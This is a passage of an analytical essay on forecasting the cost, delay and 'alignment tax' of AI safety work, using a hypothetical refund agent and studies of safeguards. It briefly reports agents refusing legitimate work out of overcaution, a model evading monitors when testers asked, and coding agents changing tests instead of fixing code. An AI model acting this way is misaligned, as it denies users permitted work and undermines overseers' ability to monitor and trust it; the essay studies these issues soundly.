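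The voice mode, Recall and the downloadable model are the clearest evidence that companies underestimated how much safety work they had left. In each case the company had a nearly finished product and a launch date, found that it had more safety work to do, and launched after finishing that work. The European standards and GPT-6.1 Astra are weaker evidence because their requirements were changing at the same time. Siri's delay is evidence only to the extent that it concerned safety, and that extent is unknown. The superalignment plan isn't evidence of underestimation, and xAI's framework shouldn't count either unless the company explains what happened.

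Excluding delays caused by a higher standard is debatable. A manager whose launch slips because the company tightened its rules after an incident has still missed the date, and incidents are common enough that a careful plan would allow for some tightening. The same argument arises over whether a new regulation "causes" an overrun. These delays should be excluded when judging how well people estimate a fixed piece of work, but included when setting a budget.

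The list can't show how often developers miss their dates. Newspapers report cancelled launches and ignore those that happen on schedule, which makes the record look worse than it is. But companies usually announce a date only when most of the work is done, so earlier delays caused by safety problems never become public, and their absence makes the record look better.

Most of the delays also can't be turned into overrun ratios. Recall was ten months late, but Microsoft didn't disclose when its security work began or how long it was supposed to take. The ratio would be 6.0 if the work was planned to take two months, and 1.5 if it was planned to take twenty. The European standards are the best exception, because the Commission's request set a start and an end date. Their ratio of 1.7 to 1.9 is close to that of the Windows security push, though a committee writing standards is doing very different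 work from a company fixing its software.

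## What would a corrected forecast for one agent look like?

If safety work overruns the way ordinary IT projects do, the refund company should set aside about $1.5 million and 11 months for work its managers estimated at $1 million and six months. It would then have roughly a four in five chance of staying within each figure, and a one in 20 chance of spending more than $3.6 million. The managers' estimate is invented, and the overrun ratios come from real IT projects, not AI agents.

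### From one estimate to a range

The median IT project cost what its managers had estimated, so the P50 is $1 million. According to Percival, 18% of the projects in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* cost more than 1.5 times their estimate, so $1.5 million is the P82 and the P80 is slightly lower.

The higher percentiles come from the power law that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to projects with a ratio above 2.0. They count 495 such projects and describe them as 26.5% of the observations, but 495 is only 10.6% of the 4,677 projects for which they had cost data. The 26.5% appears to be a share of the overrunning projects only. It implies a total of about 1,870 projects, or 40% of the sample, which is close to the 41% that went over budget in the 2025 paper. A forecaster who applied 26.5% to all projects would get a P80 of $2.5 million instead of $1.5 million.

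With a tail exponent of 1.3, the share of all projects that cost more than x times their estimate (for x above 2.0) is

0.106 × (x / 2.0)^−1.3

To find a budget, the company sets this equal to s, the chance of running over that it will accept, and solves for x:

x = 2.0 × (0.106 / s)^(1/1.3)

For the P95, s is 0.05 and x is about 3.6. For the P99, s is 0.01 and x is about 12.

The schedule needs an extra assumption. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law with a tail exponent of 2.3 to projects that ran more than 8% late, but they don't give the share of projects that did. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that the typical public-sector IT project took 24% longer than planned. If 1.24 is the median ratio, the share beyond 1.08 must be 0.5 × (1.24 / 1.08)^2.3, or about 69%. The same method as for cost then gives the last column:

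| Percentile | Cost of the safety work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| P50 | $1.0 million | 7 months |
| P80 | just under $1.5 million | 11 months |
| P90 | $2.1 million | 15 months |
| P95 | $3.6 million | 20 months |
| P99 | $12 million | 41 months |

If only half of all projects ran more than 8% late, the P80 would be just under 10 months. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study by Little in which 106 software projects at one company took, on average, twice as long as estimated. At that ratio, a six-month estimate becomes 12 months.

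The P99 cost is the least reliable number in the table. Ratios above 10 were more common in the data than the power law predicts, so $12 million may be too low. If the tail started from the same point but had the 2025 paper's exponent of 0.92, the P99 would be $26 million and the P95 $4.5 million. The P80 would not change.

Projects that exceed their budget usually exceed their schedule too, so the chance of meeting both P80 figures is between 64% (if cost and time were independent) and 80% (if the same projects always missed both).

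The average ratio in the IT data is 1.8, so the average cost would be $1.8 million, which is more than the P80. This difference matters when the company decides whether to build the agent. If the build costs $4 million as planned and the agent is worth $5.6 million, the project looks profitable with a P80 safety budget but unprofitable at the average cost. Private companies' projects had a lower average ratio, 1.4, and at that ratio the agent would be worth building.

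### A different class, target or period

The P80 budget changes a good deal with choices that the company makes before anyone starts work:

| What changes | Budget with about an 80% chance of being enough |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.5 million |
| Class: public-sector IT | $1.25 million |
| Class: railways at the first approval stage | $2.2 million |
| Target: one leak in 100,000 tasks instead of 10,000 | $2.6 million |
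| Target: one leak in a million tasks | $13 million |
| Period: three years of retesting after launch | $2.4 million |

In Budzier and Flyvbjerg's public-sector data, 18% of projects went more than 25% over budget, which is where the $1.25 million comes from. Among data-management projects, the share was 41%. A forecaster could reasonably put a refund agent in that group, because it reads and changes customer records. The $1.25 million would then be enough only about 59% of the time.

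Choosing a narrower type of IT project from the 2022 data would help less, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions. The mean ratio ranged from 1.3 for enterprise resource planning, the software that runs a company's core operations, to 2.2 for supply-chain systems, but the medians were all close to 1.0.

The safety target can affect the forecast more than the choice of class does. At the invented price of $2.60 a trial, tightening the limit from one leak in 10,000 tasks to one in 100,000 adds about $700,000 of trials, which raises the original estimate to $1.7 million before any overrun. A limit of one in a million raises it to $8.7 million. The table multiplies these new estimates by the ratio of 1.5, which brings the forecast for the strictest limit to about $13 million. That ratio may be too high for the trials themselves, since their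 price is known, but nobody knows how many times the team will have to repeat them. If the forecast is $13 million, the company would do better to redesign the agent so that it never sees a card number.

Retesting has to be added separately, because the costs in the 2022 data exclude maintenance and operations. If the supplier replaces the model four times a year, repeating the 30,000 trials each time costs $312,000 a year, or a little over $900,000 in three years. With the longer test of 170,000 trials, which allows ten leaks, retesting would cost almost $1.8 million a year.

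### Why the forecast is probably a floor

The IT data leave out cancelled projects, and Jørgensen put the share of IT projects that fail at 10–20%. If 10% of projects are cancelled, and no budget would have saved them, a P80 for all projects is the 89th percentile of the finished ones, or just under $2 million. If 15% are cancelled, the P80 is $3.1 million. At 20% there is no P80, because no budget gives a four in five chance of finishing. This is a harsh way to count, since a company can cancel a project for reasons unrelated to cost, but it shows how much the $1.5 million depends on leaving out cancelled projects.

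The sample probably also favours well-run companies. An ordinary IT team that runs short of money can drop a feature to stay on budget, but the refund company can't complete its safety work without the card-number test.

Other considerations support a lower figure. The $1 million may already include a reserve, which would make the uplift too large. If overruns grow because faults spread between components, this agent's overrun should be smaller, since it connects only to e-mail and a capped payment system. The top of the range is also the cost of finishing the work, and the company would give up long before it had spent $12 million. The reasons for a higher figure still seem stronger, mainly because this is the company's first agent and its managers have never seen this work done.

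### Does the old record still apply?

The projects in the 2022 data ended between 2002 and 2014, when people wrote the code by hand. AI now does much of that engineering, so the data may be out of date.

METR's early-2025 trial, the best-known test of how much time AI saves, found that 16 developers were 19% slower with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then chose at random whether they could use it. *IACDM* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted development, reports that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster over the 246 tasks and still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

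METR's next study (METR, 2026) gave a different result. It recruited 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, for more than 800 tasks starting in August 2025. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data using assumptions that favour AI, to try to account for the missing tasks and people, and estimated a speedup of about 20%.

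The gain also depends on who does the work. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which AI raised productivity by 26% on average. Junior developers gained the most, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

People report much larger savings than these trials found. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of the work, the medians fell to between 1.4 and 2 times. One explanation is that people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as building an unnecessary interactive dashboard. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and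 concluded that both had overstated their gains.

In another study, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of METR staff working with a coding agent and estimate how long each task would have taken without one. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x across the seven people. METR considers these figures a soft upper limit and thinks the real gain is substantially smaller.

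People work faster with newer models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 to speed up a training script needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A time saving measured at the start of a six-month project could therefore be out of date by the end. The study compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much time either saves over working without AI.

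### A saving that shrank by half

Cost figures for AI-assisted work can also contain errors that are hard to notice. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (Neves, Gama and Garcia, 2026) reports on six students who used AI to build an assistant that helps programmers navigate unfamiliar code. The students first calculated that the project would have cost 19.4 times as much without AI. After correcting two errors, they lowered the estimate to 9.9 times.

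One error was to price the AI by the amount of text it processed, although the students paid a flat monthly fee. The other was to use wages from Brazil's large cities, which were about 85% higher than local ones. The wage error accounts for nearly all of the change. Correcting it cut the estimated cost without AI from $5,678 to $3,005, which alone lowers the ratio to about 10.3.

The corrected figure still depends on a guess. The students logged 35 hours of work and estimated afterwards that professionals would have needed 329 hours without AI, but nobody did the work without AI. The project also didn't have to meet a safety standard. The ratio of 9.9 therefore doesn't justify dividing the refund company's $1 million by ten.

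### What AI does to the cost of safety work

Most of these studies measure programming, and much safety work isn't programming. Contributors at Anthropic produced about eight times as much code as before, and METR (2026) built a model to estimate how much more research that meant. In the simplest version, the overall gain is 8^β, where β is the share of the work that is coding. The gain is about 2.8 times if coding is half the work and about 1.5 times if it is a fifth. Both shares are invented, but a fifth seems plausible for a team that spends most of its time designing tests, judging results and agreeing on limits.

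METR's direct assessment of Anthropic has the same limitation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But the estimate concerns well-defined tasks, and Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

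There is little public evidence on using AI to do the safety testing itself. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulated teams of people and AI agents in 432 scenarios and searched for the cheapest team in each. The best teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs, and the bugs that still reached customers remained the largest cost. Teams with capable agents usually cost less than all-human teams, but weak agents gave no consistent saving. These results come from a simulation and cover ordinary bugs and security flaws, not an agent's harmful actions, but they suggest that a company shouldn't choose the cheapest model to run its tests.

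Records from real teams show that the work of checking is growing. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites data on 22,000 developers. Their individual productivity rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. Some of the money saved on building an agent could therefore have to be spent on making it safe. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' productivity in a year. The company measured productivity by the number of code changes merged, which can double even if nobody checks the changes properly.

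Better testing can also make safety work more expensive by revealing more problems to fix, as happened when OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own defences. A manager who had expected AI to shorten that project would have forecast too early a completion date.

Choosing what to measure and accepting the remaining risk may take longer to automate than the rest of the work. Choosing what to measure gets harder as models improve, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports for tests of ability. On accepting risk, Wang and Liu argue that agents can multiply the work done but not the number of people with the authority to approve it. If the refund company's heads of finance and security both have to sign, faster testing won't help while one of them is unconvinced.

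### Cheaper work does not mean better forecasts

AI can lower the cost of safety work without making the estimates more accurate. The overrun ratio depends on the saving that managers had already counted on:

new ratio = ordinary ratio × (1 − actual saving) / (1 − expected saving)

Suppose the refund company's safety work would cost $1 million without AI. Its managers expect AI to halve that, so they cut the estimate to $500,000, but AI saves only 20%. The work then costs $800,000, or 1.6 times the estimate, even with no other overrun. With an ordinary overrun of 1.5 as well, the final cost is $1.2 million, or 2.4 times the estimate. AI has saved the company $300,000, but the forecast is less accurate than it would have been without AI, when the final cost would have been 1.5 times the estimate.

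The developers in METR's first trial made this kind of mistake. If they had planned to finish in 24% less time and then took 19% more, their schedules would have overrun by 57% (1.19 / 0.76 ≈ 1.57). The IT record also suggests that better tools alone don't fix forecasts, since programming tools improved between 2002 and 2014 but overruns did not shrink.

Asking a model for the estimate is not reliable, since Neves and colleagues found that the models sometimes gave overly optimistic estimates of effort. The company would do better to estimate the work without AI, apply the uplift, and then subtract only savings it has measured on its own finished safety work. For a first agent it has no measured savings to subtract, so the budget stays at $1.5 million.

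### Putting the forecast into practice

The cheapest improvement is to keep records. For each agent, the company should write down the estimate, its date, what it covers and whether it is the best case or the most likely one. It should later add the actual cost up to the same cut-off date, and keep cancelled projects in the file. It should take costs from bills instead of reconstructing them, given Neves and colleagues' mistake with the flat fee. After about 20 agents, the company would have a small reference class of its own.

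Somebody who doesn't benefit from approval should make or check the estimate. That could be another department, or an outside firm that isn't bidding for the work. The team can still contribute a premortem, in which everyone imagines that the project has failed and writes down why. This should bring up problems that people tend to overlook while planning. A premortem can't replace the record of other projects, because even the thesis students' worst-case dates were too early on average.

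Percival recommends budgets between the P80 and the P95, which for the refund agent means $1.5 million to $3.6 million, with reserves pooled across projects. If the company builds ten such agents and gives each its own $500,000 reserve, the chance that all ten stay within budget is about 14% (0.82^10). If it keeps the same $5 million in one fund, the chance that the money covers all ten is about 70%, because most projects won't need their share. Both figures hold only if the overruns are independent. Ten agents that run on the same model could all need retesting in the same month, and the fund would then run out much sooner.

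The company should also set its release criteria in writing before work starts, because otherwise the team can meet any budget by testing less. For the refund agent, the criteria could be no more than three leaks in 77,500 trials, a refund cap that engineers have verified, and signatures from two named people.

The criteria should include a point at which the managers reconsider the whole project, because a project already far over budget is rarely close to finished. Under the IT power law, safety work that has already cost $2 million has an even chance of ending above $3.4 million, and work that has cost $4 million has an even chance of ending above $6.8 million. The managers could agree in advance that if spending reaches $1.5 million and the agent still fails its tests, they will either cancel it or launch a version that only drafts replies for employees to send.

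## How large is the alignment tax after the correction?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, proposed that an aligned AI would take at least 50% longer to develop than an unaligned one, or two years longer, whichever is less. Since then researchers have measured alignment taxes ranging from about 1% more computing power to a thirteenfold increase in running time. Most of these figures cover the resources needed to run a safeguard but not those needed to develop it, which managers have to estimate in advance.

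### Yudkowsky's estimate

Yudkowsky compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and computing power. One builds an aligned AI and hurries where it can, but is careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other cuts every corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. If the careless project takes two years, the careful one should take at least three. If it takes ten, the careful one should take at least twelve, because Yudkowsky caps the minimum extra time at two years.

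His main argument uses the outside view. He thought people normally need at least 50% more development time when a product has to be safe, or has to work the first time in conditions they can't test in advance. His examples include space probes that nobody can repair after launch, hospital equipment, nuclear power plants compared with coal plants, and OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security. He also claimed that NASA wrote nearly bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line.

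The NASA figure is the only one that looks like a measurement, and Yudkowsky gave no source for it. The other examples rest on his impression of how much extra work each product takes. He also chose products for which safety is famously expensive, so the examples aren't evidence of what is typical.

Cost models for safety-critical software support Yudkowsky more on effort than on time. In COCOMO II, a risk to human life adds only 26% to the effort by itself, but nearly 100% when combined with the larger test database and fuller documentation that such software usually needs. Calendar time in the model grows roughly with the cube root of effort, because managers put more people on bigger projects, so a project that needs twice the effort takes only about 25% longer. Extra people help less when steps have to happen in order, as he expected for some alignment work, because people would have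 to review the AI's most important actions.

He suspected that anyone who expects a much smaller tax is treating the best case as the normal one. The thesis students did something similar, but the typical IT project finished on budget, so optimism alone isn't enough to determine how large the tax is.

Yudkowsky also listed the extra work he expected, and his list has held up better than his analogies. It included building a separate AI to inspect the first one and being ready to stop everything when something unexpected happened. OpenAI now uses automated monitors on its models and halted some of its research after the break-in of July 2026. But Yudkowsky could have listed the right tasks without knowing how long they would take. His claim is also about superintelligence, and a refund agent should be far easier to make safe.

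### What developers say they spend

The best-known estimate of a development tax is Jan Leike's rough guess, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost didn't depend on the size of the model. If the work cost 10% as much as developing one model, it would cost only about 1% as much as developing a model ten times as expensive. But Leike expects developers to spend more on aligning a more expensive model, because more money is at stake.

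Alignment training also got faster because OpenAI could reuse data and code. It took nine months for GPT-3 and later took about three.

Recent disclosures cover only part of the alignment tax. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. The estimate covers one week at one company and leaves out salaries and delays. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents such figures as a way for the public to follow AI development. The company expects the figures to change if developers agree to slow down together.

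The headline figures in Anthropic's stock market filing of 2 November 2026 don't separate safety from other spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on $5.0 billion of short-term computing and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Some of that computing presumably went to testing and monitoring, but we can't tell how much from the total.

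A company selling shares also has a reason to make safety sound cheap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the October version that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

### What a safeguard costs to run

Leike measures a performance tax by the extra computing power that an aligned model needs to do as well as an unaligned one. If it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing power, and the tax is 100%. In his next example, a model writes four answers on 10% of its tasks, and he puts the tax at 40%. By his own definition it is 30%, because the model would have written one of the four answers anyway. In general, if a safeguard makes a share f of tasks k times as expensive, then

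tax = f × (k − 1)

This kind of tax can fall quickly. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that check questions and answers, to stop Claude from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced these classifiers. According to *Exstill* (2026), the first version cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and made Claude refuse about four more requests in every thousand.

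A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared the old design with three new ones:

| Design | Extra computing power (old design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attacks | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks questions and answers separately | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Checks each answer together with its question | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
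| Adds a cheap first check | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Uses the model's own internal activity for the first check | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the old design added 23.7%, the newest adds about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%. Most of the saving comes from running the compute-heavy classifier on only about 5.5% of traffic. The first check, which selects that traffic, adds almost no compute because it reuses calculations the model has already made.

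The 1% figure leaves out a year of research and about 1,700 hours that testers spent attacking the newest design. It also covers only certain dangerous questions. Monitoring everything an agent does takes more computing power. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. In September 2026, the company extended monitoring to all customer use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

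Safeguards can also slow an agent down. *StepGuard* (2026), *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) and *ToolFence* (2026) report running times on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents:

| Safeguard | Running time (no safeguard = 1) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 1.08 | *StepGuard* |
| Progent | 1.2 | *Think Twice Before You Act* |
| ToolFence | 1.63 | *ToolFence* |
| Tool-Guard | 3.7 | *Think Twice Before You Act* |
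| Drift | 7.3 | *Think Twice Before You Act* |
| CaMeL | 12.95 | *ToolFence* |

The three papers used different set-ups, so small differences in their results mean little. The large differences depend mostly on how often a safeguard calls a language model. ToolFence approves any action that matches a plan without calling a model, while CaMeL has a model write code repeatedly for each task.

A slow safeguard isn't always expensive. Tool-Guard takes about three times as long as Progent but uses less than half as many tokens. CaMeL's average of 82 seconds per task would be too long for a live conversation, but the refund company's customers wouldn't notice the delay in an e-mail reply.

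### A safeguard that can save or cost money

The size of the tax also depends on what the user wants from the agent. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave a coding agent written rules drawn from 461 records of past failures. Under one rule, the agent must fix the program rather than change the test when a test fails. The agent attempted each of 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without them. Each task contained a trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

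With the rules, an average run cost $0.162 instead of $0.158 (2.5% more) and took 3.9% longer. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. The share of fully successful runs, in which the agent handled the trap correctly and finished all the legitimate work, rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The cost per successful run therefore fell from $0.73 to $0.46, which is a negative tax of about 37%.

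But the agent also became too cautious, refusing or abandoning legitimate work in 19.3% of runs. It finished all the legitimate work in 42% of runs, down from 49%, although that drop could be due to chance. For a user who cares only about that work, the cost per finished run rose from $0.32 to $0.39, a tax of 20%.

Ordinary work contains fewer traps than these tasks did, so Dai and Wang's rules would prevent fewer failures there. The refund company might see a small saving or a small cost. The rules are also only instructions, so they wouldn't replace a cap in the payment system.

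### Lost ability and needless refusals

Safety training can make a model worse at other things. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. After training on a set of simple refusals, two of these models lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy on reasoning tests. Training on another set of safety examples reduced accuracy less but was also less effective at making the models safe.

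Part of this loss seems avoidable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts from the idea that safety examples harm a model's reasoning because a person or another model wrote them in a different style from its own. The researchers rewrote the examples to match the model's style. With one set of examples, average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than after ordinary training, and with another it was 21.2% higher. The models stayed about as safe. The further the examples were from the model's own style, the more its reasoning suffered.

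*SAVeR²* (2026) proposes another remedy, which is to reward the model for results that a program can check. The paper defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model and counts any improvement as zero, so a survey of papers that use this definition would slightly overstate the tax.

Averages can also hide which users bear the alignment tax. Anthropic's newest classifier refuses 0.05% of customer requests, which hardly anyone would notice. But *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences for hazards, and Sonnet 5 refused to process 37.6% of the harmless ones, Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, and Haiku 4.5 refused none. A biologist could find one model almost useless for a legitimate job while other customers see no tax. The refund agent could likewise be almost useless to customers whose complaints happen to look like fraud.

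### Correcting an estimated tax

A company can measure the running cost of a safeguard, but it has to estimate the development cost before the work is done. Call the estimated cost of the safety work S and the estimated cost of the build C, so the estimated tax is S/C. If each overruns, the actual costs are S and C times their overrun ratios, and

corrected tax = (S / C) × (safety overrun ratio / build overrun ratio)

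The refund company expects to spend $1 million on safety and $4 million on the build, a tax of 25%. The ratios below are illustrative:

| Safety overrun ratio | Build overrun ratio | Corrected tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 25% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 3.0 | 1.2 | 62.5% |

If the build and the safety work both overrun by 80%, the company spends $9 million instead of $5 million, but the alignment tax stays at 25%. Underestimating safety work therefore raises the tax only if managers underestimate the build by a smaller percentage.

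Nobody has compared the two ratios for agents. Safety work could well have the higher ratio, because nobody knows how many rounds of testing it will need, and because it comes late and has to accommodate any earlier changes to the design. But a faulty component or a new model can make both kinds of work more expensive at once, which brings the ratios closer.

An alignment tax of 25% to 50% seems reasonable for the refund company. It would be 25% if safety work overran by about as much as the build, and 50% if the cost of safety work doubled, as the time roughly did in the Windows security push, while the build stayed on budget.

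A single project could still end far outside that range. In the IT record, 18% of projects cost about 5.5 times their estimate and the rest finished roughly on budget. If the build and the safety work each follow that pattern independently, the tax stays at 25% about 70% of the time, because either both overrun or neither does. About 15% of the time only the safety work overruns, and the tax is 138%. In the remaining 15% only the build overruns, and the tax is less than 5%.

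The tax can also rise while the total cost falls. If AI halved the cost of the build to $2 million but cut the cost of the safety work by only a fifth, to $800,000, the tax would rise from 25% to 40%. The company's total cost would fall from $5 million to $2.8 million. Managers who track only the percentage could mistake this saving for a problem with safety.

### Correcting an estimated delay

The delay depends on how much of the safety work the company can do during the build. Suppose the build takes 12 months (an invented figure), and the safety work takes either the planned six months or the 11 months of the P80 forecast:

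| When the team does the safety work | Delay if it takes 6 months | Delay if it takes 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| All after the build | 6 months | 11 months |
| Half during the build, half after | 3 months | 5.5 to 8 months |
| All at once, starting six months before the build ends | none | 5 months |

The middle row gives a range because the delay depends on when the overrun happens. The delay is 5.5 months if both halves overrun equally, and 8 months if the whole overrun comes after the build. The second case is more likely, because the team finds problems and has to repeat work once it runs the final tests, which need a finished agent. Since those tests can't be done during the build, some delay is almost certain.

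If the company leaves all the safety work until the end, the planned delay is 50% of the build time, which matches Yudkowsky's figure. The P80 delay is 92%. If the company does half the safety work early, the planned delay is 25%. Yudkowsky's claim about time is therefore plausible for a team that leaves safety until last, but probably too high for one that starts early and stays on schedule.

A delay in the build can hide a delay in the safety work. In the bottom row, if the build also runs five months late, both finish in month 17 and safety seems to cause no delay. The managers would discover the problem only on a later project, when the build was on time.

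How much a delay matters depends on the competition. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, imagines an AI that improves so suddenly that its owner gains control of the future. A rival that finished 100 days later would lose, even if its system were twice as capable and half the price. If AI instead takes over the economy over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and quality and price decide the outcome. The refund company is much closer to the second case.

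A large developer can partly choose whether safety work delays new capabilities or has other drawbacks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Taking computing power for safety from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers gives them less service but causes no delay. In Gan's main example, early safety work that uses computing power taken from customers cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements.

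### Is the tax negative when customers want safe agents?

*Alignment Tax*, a reference page for AI safety researchers, describes two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If aligning a system would make it useless, people have to choose between an unaligned system and none.

Some alignment work goes beyond the first extreme and makes the product better. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Customers would probably have preferred InstructGPT even if OpenAI had used much more computing power to run GPT-3, because GPT-3 hadn't learned to follow instructions. Alignment work should also make agents better products, since a company won't pay for an agent that deletes its files.

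This argument works best when the buyer would suffer the harm. The refund company gains directly from an agent that doesn't pay undeserved refunds, so it would want that work done even if it weren't considered safety work. A leaked card number mostly hurts a customer, and the company pays only if someone traces the leak or a regulator fines it. Leike also notes that the InstructGPT comparison left out content restrictions, which protect other people and can annoy the user.

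So the negative tax is real for reliability and doubtful for harms to third parties. It also depends on the baseline. If no customer would buy the agent without safety work, the tax is measured against an "otherwise similar unaligned system" that the company couldn't have sold.

### Expensive safeguards for a few actions

A company can also keep the tax low by reserving its most expensive safeguards for the most dangerous actions. A safeguard that makes an action 100 times as expensive adds about 10% to the total cost if it applies to one action in 1,000 (by the formula above, 0.001 × 99 ≈ 0.1).

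*Agent-Sentry* (2026) tested a system in which simple automatic checks settle most of an agent's actions and a language model judges only the remaining 3.1%. The average delay is 0.073 seconds per task, compared with 2.4 seconds if the model judges every action.

The saving depends on finding the dangerous actions cheaply. A safeguard can't help with a dangerous action that the first check misses, and false alarms are expensive. Suppose the first check sends 5.5% of all actions to the safeguard, the same share that Anthropic's classifier passes on. If the safeguard makes each of those actions cost 100 times as much, it would add about 545% to the total cost instead of 10%. Anthropic can afford to pass on that many because its second check is fairly cheap.

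For the refund company, human review is the expensive safeguard. At the invented prices used earlier, the agent uses $0.60 of computing power per e-mail, and having an employee check it costs $2. Checking every e-mail therefore adds a tax of 333%, far more than the 20% that OpenAI reports for monitoring. If employees check only requests for large refunds, which make up one e-mail in 20, the tax falls to about 17%. The company can find these requests easily because the agent has to enter the refund amount. Leaks are harder to find because any reply could contain a card number.

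Leike considers the tax on using AI for alignment research. If the research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to only 11%. A developer could therefore afford very expensive safeguards on the AI systems doing this research, even if it couldn't afford them on everything it sells.

### Does the tax grow with capability?

The strongest evidence for a falling tax comes from problems that stay the same, such as stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, but more capable models bring new problems. Leike expects today's alignment methods to stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and developers would then have to pay for new methods. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

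In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as it flagged the previous model. But Astra is better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect weaker monitoring instead of better behaviour, though OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better aligned. OpenAI considered Astra safer than the previous model but still added monitoring to customers' use of it.

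More capable agents also get more valuable jobs, and mistakes in them do more harm. If the refund company tightened its limit from one leak in 10,000 tasks to one in 100,000, its tax would rise from 25% to about 43% before any overrun. At one in a million, the tax would be about 218%, far above the corrected range's upper end of 50%.

The total tax can therefore rise even as the tax per safeguard falls, because developers need more safeguards and stricter limits. The refund company can benefit from cheaper safeguards as long as its agent issues only small refunds. OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep their tax down this way, because each new model they sell is supposed to do more than the last.

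## Does an underestimated safety bill lead developers to cut corners?

An underestimate is most likely to make a company cut corners when the launch date is already set. The final tests need a finished agent, so they come last, and any delay in earlier work leaves less time for them.

Suppose the refund company plans a 12-month build, three months of final tests and a launch at the end of month 15 (all invented figures). The typical public-sector IT project took 24% longer than planned, and a build that late would leave about four days for the tests. A 10% delay would leave 1.8 months. If the number of trials shrank in proportion to that time, the company would run 18,000 instead of 30,000, and finding no leaks would support an upper limit of one leak in 6,000 tasks instead of one in 10,000. The company could finish trials faster by running more copies of the agent, but this wouldn't speed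 up repairs, because the team has to see the results of one round before it knows what to fix for the next.

The overrun ratio wouldn't reveal this, because the agent would still launch on the planned date.

### When it pays to ship

A simple rule predicts when a company will stop testing. Let D be what another week of delay costs the company, and H the harm to anyone that another week of work would prevent. The company would pay for only a share k of that harm, through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. If it cares only about profit, it ships when

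D > k × H

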